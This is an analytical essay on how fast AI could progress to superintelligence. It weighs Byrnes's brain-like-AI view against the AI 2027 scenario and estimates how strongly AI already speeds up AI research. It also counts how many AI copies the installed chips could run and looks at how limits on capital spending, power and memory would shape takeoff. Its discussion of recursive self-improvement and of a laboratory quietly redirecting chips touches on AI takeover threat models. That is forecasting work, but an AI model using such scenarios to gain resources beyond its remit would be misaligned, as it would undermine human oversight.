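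Greenblatt put the chance of the small-team story at about 3 percent, defining it as a team with fewer than the equivalent of 32 H100s, a common AI chip, going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thought a large jump from a new method was more likely, with about a 10 percent chance that one worth at least two years of ordinary progress would come before AI can fully automate AI research. He also thought the massive investment should move people toward slow takeoff by a factor of about two, somewhat less than Christiano's rule gives for today's revenue.

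In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would not need the long series of small improvements that made language models far more efficient. Critics expect any successor to improve the same way, but he thinks the language models' gains came largely from their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute.

Of the three explanations, his keeps the most of the 2021 fast-takeoff view. He still expects a small team to succeed in a neglected branch of AI, with a precursor that earns nothing. But he no longer thinks takeoff has to come from AI improving itself, because he argues that a system good enough at research to do that will already be good at everything else. Language models reaching superintelligence by themselves would count against him most directly, and in 2025 he expected an answer "quite soon". His claim that the last stage will be short would be refuted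 if a brain-like system first worked at great expense and then improved over several years. No amount of spending on language models could refute any of this, so the buildout is neither evidence against his view nor a reason to adopt it.

### A jump inside a heavily funded laboratory

The AI Futures Project published its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, one leading company has AI systems that program better than any person by spring 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Byrnes agrees that the world could change radically within months, but he disagrees about the cause. He estimates that getting from an unremarkable system to superintelligence would take 30 person-years of work or less, whereas *AI 2027* involves millions of person-years.

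Both views fit a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

**speed of improvement = effort spent on improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it**

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because he thinks improvements will be easy to find. In *AI 2027*, improvements are hard to find and keep getting harder, but research effort grows even faster because AI systems supply it. If the next improvement is 10 times harder to find and the company has 100 times as much research effort, progress is 10 times as fast.

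Automating AI research requires an enormous number of chips, and a company has to buy or rent them first. In this version of the view, a fast takeoff depends on heavy early spending. Proponents accept that money, power and chip supply limit growth, but think the limits are loose enough to allow one. They do not expect funding to collapse in the next few years, because if AI companies are close to automating their own research and much office work, their revenue should keep growing quickly.

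This version of the fast-takeoff view drops the assumption that a small team would build the AI, along with Yudkowsky's expectation that a precursor would have little economic value. It keeps his claim that improvement compounds once AI does the research. Capital spending no longer distinguishes this view from Christiano's, because both expect companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars before the last stage. They disagree about how long that stage takes, which depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research.

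### How much AI speeds up AI research so far

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected the main measurements in September. Tom Cunningham, who led the work, is an economist at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed-up that Anthropic's technical staff reported from using Claude, April 2026 | about 4 times |
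| Gain in productivity that technical workers reported in METR's survey, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | up about 8 times |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research, April 2026 | 64 percent, up from 50 percent for 2025 models |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models for its own staff, six months to July 2026 | up 100 times |

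The first two rows are people's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used early-2025 AI tools. The amount of code is an even weaker guide. If the eightfold increase and the 45-fold increase in Anthropic's prospectus count the same thing, the amount of code rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and nobody has suggested that research increased that much. OpenAI's figure shows that the company values its own coding models much more than before, but the figure is a share, and nobody outside the company knows how small it was at the start.

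Laboratories' tests of AI on research tasks also give mixed results. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on well-defined optimization problems, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. Even so, these results fit poorly with Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain ordinary tools, like a good code editor.

Cunningham and colleagues then asked whether the feedback is strong enough for AI to keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. Automating research does not guarantee this, because new ideas can become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

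**return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress**

For the return to research, they used estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. Efficiency therefore grew in proportion to effort, so the return is 1. The last number is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The middle number then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

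Suppose efficiency triples and the index rises by seven points. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, effort grows nearly threefold, which is about enough to triple efficiency again. If each point adds only 9 percent, effort less than doubles, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

The 9 percent figure comes from Anthropic's own models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes research four times as productive, that is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The table applies the same method to the lower estimates from METR's survey. The last column gives the ratio r from the earlier example of compounding improvements, where the process runs away when r reaches 1.

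| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the feedback (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 15% | about 1 |

So AI would have to make researchers roughly 10 times as productive as they were in early 2025. At r = 0.56, the feedback would make algorithms improve a little over twice as fast in the long run, which is a large change but not a runaway process.

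The conclusion is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. A 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model is a tenfold improvement a year. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the requirement from 15 to about 7 percent per point, which the fourfold speed-up would already meet. METR's lower figures would still fall short.

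An average over 16 points also may not show a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain was about 19 percent per point, which is above either requirement. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation also leaves out the money loop, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips.

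Other considerations suggest an acceleration might not last. AI may improve only some parts of the work. If two necessary steps in training use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double overall efficiency. Better methods may also need larger training runs to produce gains. One study estimated that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better methods do need larger runs, a laboratory whose AI finds them could still have to wait for data centers.

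Forecasts vary widely, though they cover different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is trying to build such an AI.

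The clearest evidence against the AI Futures Project's view would be a laboratory that had automated most of its research while its models kept improving at the old rate. An acceleration in only a few fields would be harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration could well come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and spread slowly to the rest of the economy. AI research might then speed up dramatically while world output barely changed, and Christiano's test would not detect the change until the gains reached work that is harder to check.

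## Whether large inference fleets make a late jump bigger

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI could keep speeding up its own research with a fixed number of chips. The buildout has made that number very large. Early investment shrinks the spending overhang, but a developer who finds a much better system late could run it on the installed chips almost immediately. The spending that Christiano expected to smooth out progress could also make a late jump bigger.

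### How many copies could start at once

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run with a public estimate. If the run took 100 days, the cluster averaged about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Running the finished model takes far less. Suppose it uses 1 trillion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP. A copy that writes 15 tokens a second, faster than most people read, then needs 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The cluster that trained the model could run about two million copies of it:

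**(6 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (3 × 10¹³) = 2 million**

Davidson separately reached a similar figure. In an interview quoted in the LessWrong post *Counting AGIs*, he predicted that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, each producing 10 words a second, and that the figure for GPT-6 would be 30 million.

The same calculation for all the world's AI chips needs a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). One H100 performs 1,979 trillion such operations a second (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Together those chips could perform about 4 × 10²² operations a second, enough for 1.3 billion copies, nearly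 700 times as many as the training cluster could run.

That count is a year old. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. At that rate the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed slightly slower growth, 2.25-fold a year, and projected 100 million by the end of 2027.

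The answer depends heavily on how much compute one copy needs.

| Compute for one copy | FLOP per second | Grok 4's training cluster | Chips sold by end of 2025 | Projected stock, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 3 × 10¹³ | 2 million | 1.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
| A common guess for the human brain | 10¹⁵ | 60,000 | 40 million | 100 million |
| Davidson's human-level system | 10¹⁶ | 6,000 | 4 million | 10 million |

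The jump would be largest if the new system also took little compute to train. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could supply in under four months. The world's stock of compute would then be about 20 million times that of the machine that trained the system, instead of 700 times. The buildout would matter most in this scenario, although none of the spending would have helped to find the method.

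### Why a copy is not a worker

The copy counts for the installed chips are upper limits because they assume that every chip works at its peak speed. Memory is one reason chips fall short of that speed. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read all the parameters in use. An H100 can do enough arithmetic for about 990 tokens a second from the model in the example. But if each parameter takes up one byte, the chip can read all trillion parameters from memory only about three times a second. To keep the arithmetic busy, the chips have to produce the next token for about 300 copies during each reading. Each copy also keeps a record of its own task in memory, and that record is long for an agent that has been working for hours, so there may not be room for 300 copies.

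For this reason, AI 2027's forecasters count research agents by how fast chips read from memory, not by FLOP. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models prefill, when chips process the text a user supplies, separately from decode, when they write the answer. Memory mainly limits decode. Newer chips have eased the problem, and Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

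The count falls again because not all chips are in use all the time. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, since chips take one or two quarters to install. Running chips also spend time waiting for data or requests. The estimate of two million copies on Grok 4's cluster needs less correction, because the 6 × 10¹⁹ figure comes from operations the cluster completed. It may still be too high, since running a model can waste more of a chip's time than training one.

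A model that writes nine tokens of private reasoning for every token of useful work does a tenth as much as its raw speed suggests. Suppose 14 million H100-equivalents are running, memory and waiting hold them to a third of peak speed, and reasoning takes up nine tokens in ten. The estimate of 1.3 billion copies then falls to about 30 million, and the estimate of two million on the training cluster falls to 200,000 or fewer. The one-third and nine-in-ten figures are illustrative guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of several.

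A different method gives about the same answer. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed used the prices of AI services to estimate that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert human labor on tasks that current models can already do. On that basis, 14 million H100-equivalents do the work of 28 million people at any moment. Because chips run day and night, that equals about 120 million people working 40 hours a week. Milkweed put the number of human knowledge workers at roughly 1 billion.

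Estimates for a single company vary just as widely. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates millions of digital workers, but only about 100,000 if each needs the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of a human brain. Epoch AI warns that these are not full replacements for people, since current systems cannot do many of the things people do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that a later system that can do those things would amount to perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at more than ten times human speed.

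### Altman's argument about overhang, and his chip factories

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the stock of chips as an argument for building AGI soon. He wrote that a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI arrived early, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Hadshar and Lintz made the strongest case they could for this view in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither fully accepted it. They argued that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, since a new chip technology or a surge of investment could suddenly increase the supply of compute. A ban on large training runs would add to the overhang directly, because chips would keep accumulating while the largest run stayed the same size.

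They concluded that it might be worth giving up some time before takeoff to gain time during it, when researchers could study powerful systems and governments could respond to them. One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. Another replied that if compute and capital matter a lot, moving early could still help.

Within a year of his essay, Altman was trying to increase the supply of chips. In January 2024, Ludlow, Bass and colleagues reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips factories* that he expected a chip shortage to last well into the future. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the sum under discussion was up to $7 trillion. Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, doubted that Altman would raise that much, but noted that even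 1 percent of it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely argued that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about, and that cheaper compute speeds up AI without necessarily improving our understanding of it.

Altman's essay and Lovely's objection compare different scenarios. The table assumes a chip stock of 1 today and a decisive system arriving some years later.

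| World | Growth in the stock of chips | Arrival of the decisive system | Chips at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | doubles every year | 3 years | 8 |
| Later arrival | doubles every year | 6 years | 64 |
| Chip drive, same date | grows 2.5-fold a year | 3 years | 16 |
| Chip drive, earlier date | grows 2.5-fold a year | 2 years 3 months | 8 |

Hadshar and Lintz compare the baseline with a later arrival of AGI, and find that there would be fewer chips if AGI came early. Lovely compares the baseline with a push to make more chips, and finds that there would be more chips if factories expanded. Both are right, because they compare the baseline with different scenarios. Altman's two positions conflict only if his factories would add chips without bringing AGI forward enough to offset the increase.

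That depends on what is holding AGI back. If AGI arrives when the largest training run reaches a certain size, building chips faster brings it forward, and the chip stock at that point is about the same, as in the last row. But developers would have had nine fewer months to improve their methods, which leaves more algorithmic overhang, and chips would keep arriving faster afterward. If AGI requires a new idea, extra chips accumulate until someone has it, and the third row applies. Someone who shares Byrnes's view should be more opposed to faster chip building than someone who expects larger versions of today's models to reach AGI.

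### More time beforehand, and a faster finish

The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a numerical model to argue against early spending. It treats AI ability as the sum of the logarithms of money spent, FLOP per dollar, and ability per FLOP. The explosive phase begins when the sum reaches a fixed level, at which AI can do about 90 percent of cognitive work. If developers spend ten times more, they can reach that level with algorithms a tenth as good. This leaves AI researchers an extra factor of ten in software improvements to find, and software is what they can improve fastest.

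More spending on training also means more copies of the AI to do research. In the model, spending 100 times as much on training pays for a system ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data. The cluster is 100 times larger, but each copy needs only ten times as much compute to run, so ten times as many copies can start when training ends. The post assumes that research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so ten times as many copies do about 3.2 times as much research.

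In one comparison, money entered AI three times faster before the explosive phase than in the baseline. The peak speed of progress rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year when the model left out the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 when it included them. The absolute speeds mean little because some of the parameters are arbitrary. The comparison suggests that the extra copies matter much more than the leftover software improvements, but it relies on the square-root assumption. Better chains of reasoning would also shrink the effect, because slow versions of a system that need a lot of compute would appear before versions efficient enough to run in large numbers.

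The result applies only to short timelines. With enough time, spending reaches its ceiling before the explosive phase whether or not it started early, so early spending doesn't change the stock of chips or the peak speed. It only gives people longer to study capable systems. A commenter added that the model understates the benefit of spending early because it keeps the spending overhang at a fixed size, when the overhang actually doubles every couple of years as the world buys more AI chips.

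The post measures the peak speed after AI can do most cognitive work, whereas Christiano's test concerns economic growth before the fastest stage. Early spending could lengthen the period when AI is only partly capable, as it did in the calculation based on Davidson's simpler rule, and still make the last stage faster. Evidence that the buildout has brought useful AI sooner is therefore not evidence against a very fast last stage.

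### Taking chips from paying users

Most of the world's chips are already in use, though the copy counts treat them as available for a better system. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* described demand growing faster than supply in the spring of 2026, mainly because agents can work for hours on one request. AI companies were tightening usage limits, and rental prices for the four-year-old H100 were rising after years of decline. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of a chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

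No single laboratory controls much of the stock either. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, and together they used 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation. The total was probably still under half with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. Other chips are used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or run smaller companies' models. OpenAI's fleet was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up 17-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At peak speed it could run 110 million copies of the model in the example, or a few million after the same corrections.

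According to Anthropic's accounts, each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly $7 of revenue. If it cut off every customer for a month to take back the chips, it would lose about $6.8 billion in sales at its October run rate, and many customers would not come back. Even if it also took the chips that serve free users, its compute for training, research and internal use would grow by at most half, because about two thirds of its compute already goes there.

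A company could rent more chips instead. In 2026, Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Chips move to whoever values them most, but xAI had capacity it was not using well. Moving chips from satisfied customers with long contracts would take longer and cost more.

These costs mostly limit what one company could do in secret. If the company sells its new system, it avoids them, because customers will run the system on the chips that already serve them. A cloud company can replace one model with another on the same machines much faster than it can build a data center. The larger the fleet, the more work a better model can take over soon after release. But the fleet was already running copies of the old model, so the gain is the difference between the two models rather than a billion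 entirely new workers.

The laboratories' share of the world's compute is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the compute in newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If two laboratories together held a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. A late jump would then start from a larger private fleet than it would today, though that fleet would still have to serve users.

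### Experiments need the same chips

Even a laboratory with millions of AI researchers would have to test their ideas. Most ideas in AI research need a training run, if only a small one, and that run uses chips that could otherwise run more researchers. Economists describe the trade-off with a standard formula, in which E is compute for experiments and L is the research work done by people and AI, both measured relative to today:

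**speed of research = (½ E^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is well above 1, clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. When σ is near 0, research cannot go faster than the experiments allow. The table multiplies research work by 100, first with the same number of chips for experiments and then with 50% more. That 50% is the most that Anthropic could gain by cutting off its customers. The equal weights are an assumption.

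| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with the same chips | Speed with 1.5 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 36 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 12 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 0 | no change | 1.5 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu published estimates at both ends of this range in 2025, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic version gave 2.58, so AI researchers could speed up progress enormously without new chips. Their other version, which accounted for useful experiments needing more compute as the leading models grow, gave about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more compute. The data cover only four companies over a decade in which compute and staff mostly grew together, which makes it hard to tell how well one can replace the other.

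The *AI 2027* scenario takes a position between them. Its leading company runs 200,000 copies of a system that programs better than any person, which the forecasters consider equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times faster. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because compute for experiments is limited and extra programming has diminishing returns. By Milkweed's figure, running 200,000 ordinary copies would take about 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The other 94 percent could go to experiments or customers.

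The laboratories' own figures support the same conclusion, though they are hard to convert into a number of agents. Coding models' share of OpenAI's research compute rose a hundredfold. If those models now used just 1 percent of the company's 2025 fleet, they would do the work of about 34,000 people at any moment.

If experiments limit research, the installed chips would be useful to a laboratory with a new system mainly for running tests. Taking over every AI chip operating at the end of 2025 would have multiplied OpenAI's compute by seven to nine. With σ near 0, research could speed up by no more than that factor, even with unlimited AI researchers. With σ at 2.58, a laboratory would need few chips beyond its own, and the size of the world's fleet would mostly determine how quickly other people could use the resulting system.

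## What happens when AI spending can no longer grow quickly

The world's stock of AI chips grows quickly because companies spend far more on them each year, and that cannot continue for long. AI spending equals about 3 percent of US output, so five more doublings would bring it to 96 percent. Well before then, spending has to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. Headroom is how far spending can still rise before money, power or chip supply stops it.

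Takeoff speed depends partly on whether human-level AI arrives before or after the point when AI spending can no longer grow quickly. If a convincing system appears before then, investors can multiply their spending and speed up the last stage. If it appears later, they can add little more, and further progress has to come from better chips and methods.

### How much headroom is left

The four largest companies plan about $730 billion of capital spending in 2026, or 2.3 percent of US output. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' analysis, also lists the plans of Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius, which bring the total to $973 billion, or 3 percent. Some of this pays for warehouses and rockets, but Epoch AI estimated in May that AI capex alone was close to $1 trillion a year.

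The table shows the years in which each total would first pass 5 percent and 10 percent of US output, if output grows by 5 percent a year including inflation.

| Yearly growth in spending | Four companies pass 5% | Four companies pass 10% | Eight companies pass 5% | Eight companies pass 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (the four companies' 2026 plans) | 2028 | 2029 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 60% | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 | 2029 |
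| 40% | 2029 | 2032 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 23% | 2031 | 2036 | 2030 | 2034 |

At this year's growth rate, the four companies would reach 5 percent in about a year and a half and 10 percent in just under three years. Forecasters already expect slower growth. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to increase capex by 106 percent in 2026 and by 60 percent in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. Colette Kress of Nvidia forecast in August that the five largest American buyers would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026).

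Neither 5 nor 10 percent is a hard limit. British railway investment peaked at 7.3 percent of GDP, so 10 percent would be a larger boom. But AI companies sell to the whole world, and 10 percent of US output is less than 3 percent of world output. If AI made the economy grow much faster, the limit would rise too.

A laboratory can also increase its compute by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, so their share could rise at most five- to sevenfold. Epoch AI calculates that once their share can no longer rise, increasing their compute fourfold every year would require the world's AI capex to more than double every year. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

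### Cash and debt

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five largest American cloud companies was growing by about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by about 23 percent. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed the cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

That seems to have happened on schedule. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, not enough to offset the others. Alphabet and Meta ran short before the 2027 dates that their individual trends implied. Fitzgerald notes that part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European fine and from stocking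 up on chip systems for sale.

If the companies had to fund all their spending from cash flow, it could grow by only about 23 percent a year (last row of the table), but they can also borrow. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America's highest capex forecast for 2027 implies a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24. That is 14 percent of the forecast spending, and companies this profitable can probably keep borrowing that share for a few years.

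Companies with weaker finances can borrow if a stronger company shares the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt for a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the rest.

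Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The lenders and Broadcom want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would cost around $700 billion, more than three times the value of the bonds the five cloud companies issued in nine months. The guarantors' finances are also getting tighter. Google backs the rent on several of Anthropic's data centers while its free cash flow is negative.

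The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and have much weaker credit than Google, so capital could limit them before it limits the largest buyers. Oracle, itself a large buyer, expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, when it plans to stop relying on outside money, according to United Daily News' *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). In July, FactSet (2026) described a general expectation that growth would slow within a few years, but noted that each wave of larger models had so far delayed the peak.

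### Power, memory and construction time

Dean and Patel (2025) argue in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that suppliers could expand much faster if AI companies paid them enough. Nvidia's 2025 earnings would cover three years of TSMC's capex. Power generation is only about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so paying double for gas turbines would raise the total by about 7 percent. Turbine makers have been cautious because demand collapsed after they expanded in the early 2000s.

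Workers may be harder to find than turbines. The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, employs over 5,000 people. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Connecting a large new power source to the grid also takes more than five years, so some developers generate power on site.

The other possible limit is memory. AI chips need a fast, stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it can stop growth by itself. Dean and Patel cite a SemiAnalysis projection that China would ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because it could not make enough of this memory. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects memory to be a worse bottleneck than power worldwide, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. That page only summarizes a podcast, but the rise in memory prices since 2025 is consistent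 with his view.

More money can shorten some of these delays but not remove them. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a project takes, from planning it to using the result, at different levels of spending by one laboratory.

| What the laboratory needs | Its spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
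| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, although the same article later mentions eight months and allows that it could be four. Longer lead times slow spending because investors prefer to see what each step earns before paying for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay that to around 2035. Adding one year for each of the nearly two tenfold steps gives about 2032, so the 2035 date depends on how the delays accumulate.

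The slowdown had not appeared among the leading laboratories by late 2026. Compute spending was still growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and the record for the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Anthropic's lenders did not wait for each step to pay off, although the argument assumes investors will. But Microsoft missed its spending plans because outside data centers were late, and growth in the compute added worldwide each quarter has fallen from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

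One year is a weak test because, with a lead time of about two years, the data centers that opened in 2026 reflect decisions from around 2024. If longer lead times have made companies more cautious since then, the effect should appear in 2027 and 2028.

### How much effective compute would slow

Suppose a laboratory's spending and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, while FLOP per dollar rises by 30 percent a year, Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips. Effective compute then grows almost 12-fold a year. If spending growth falls to 10 percent a year and nothing else changes, effective compute grows 4.3-fold a year.

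The last column shows how long it would take to cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between partial and full automation.

| | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 11.7 | 3.7 years |
| Spending slows, the rest holds | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3 | 4.3 | 6.3 years |
| Algorithms slow as well | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.43 | 2.0 | 12.9 years |
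| AI speeds up algorithms | 1.1 | 1.3 | 10 | 14.3 | 3.5 years |

The other two factors might not stay on trend. Slower sales would leave chip companies with less money for research, so FLOP per dollar could improve more slowly. It could also jump in the short run, because Nvidia charges about four times the direct cost of its products. If competition halved that price, a buyer would get twice as many for the same money.

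Algorithmic efficiency matters more, and its growth could speed up or slow down. Laboratories have improved their methods while their compute for experiments was growing very quickly. In the third row, algorithmic progress slows to the growth rate of compute, 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43, as it eventually would if research depended entirely on experiments. In the fourth row, AI systems do enough of the research to make up for the slower growth in spending. The tenfold rate in that row matches the 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues considered for the whole process of building a model. If AI can sustain that rate without much new compute, the spending limit hardly affects takeoff speed.

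Ignoring improvements in algorithms, compute growth would be 3.8 times slower than the recent pace. That agrees with the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, which predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that matching the last six years of scaling would take 20 to 25 years. According to the post, the machine that trained GPT-4 in 2022 performed about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and the one planned for Abilene in 2026 would perform about 150 times as many. At 1.43-fold growth a year, another 150-fold increase would take 14 years.

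In a 2026 online discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord predicted slightly slower progress that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after its initial training. While that stage is small, they can make it ten times larger without increasing the total cost much. Ord thought roughly one more tenfold increase remained before it cost as much as the initial training. After that, each further increase raises the total cost substantially, so a limit on spending matters much more.

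Even if AI spending stopped growing, the world's stock of AI chips would still become much larger. If the stock reaches 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with 30 million added that year, and spending then stays flat, continued purchases of better chips would bring the total to about 290 million by the end of 2030. This assumes nobody retires old chips. Epoch AI therefore rejects the idea that AI progress would hit a "wall" around 2029.

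### Human-level AI before and after the limit

The growing stock of chips matters because it counteracts the loss of headroom. In the next table, spending grows by 60 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 and by 10 percent a year afterward, and each dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year.

| When the decisive system arrives | How far yearly spending could still rise, up to 10% of US output | Chips installed (H100-equivalents) |
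|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 4.4 times | 50 million |
| End of 2028 | 1.9 times | 240 million |
| End of 2033 | 1.5 times | 2.4 billion |

The case for a slow takeoff after the limit depends on the middle column. A developer who proves the value of AI in 2033 can attract only 50% more money, and systems just below human level will have been on sale for years because effective compute has been growing slowly. In Davidson's model, the same thing happens to early spenders, who can't increase their share of chips any further. Epoch AI claims more generally that slower growth in compute will slow AI progress.

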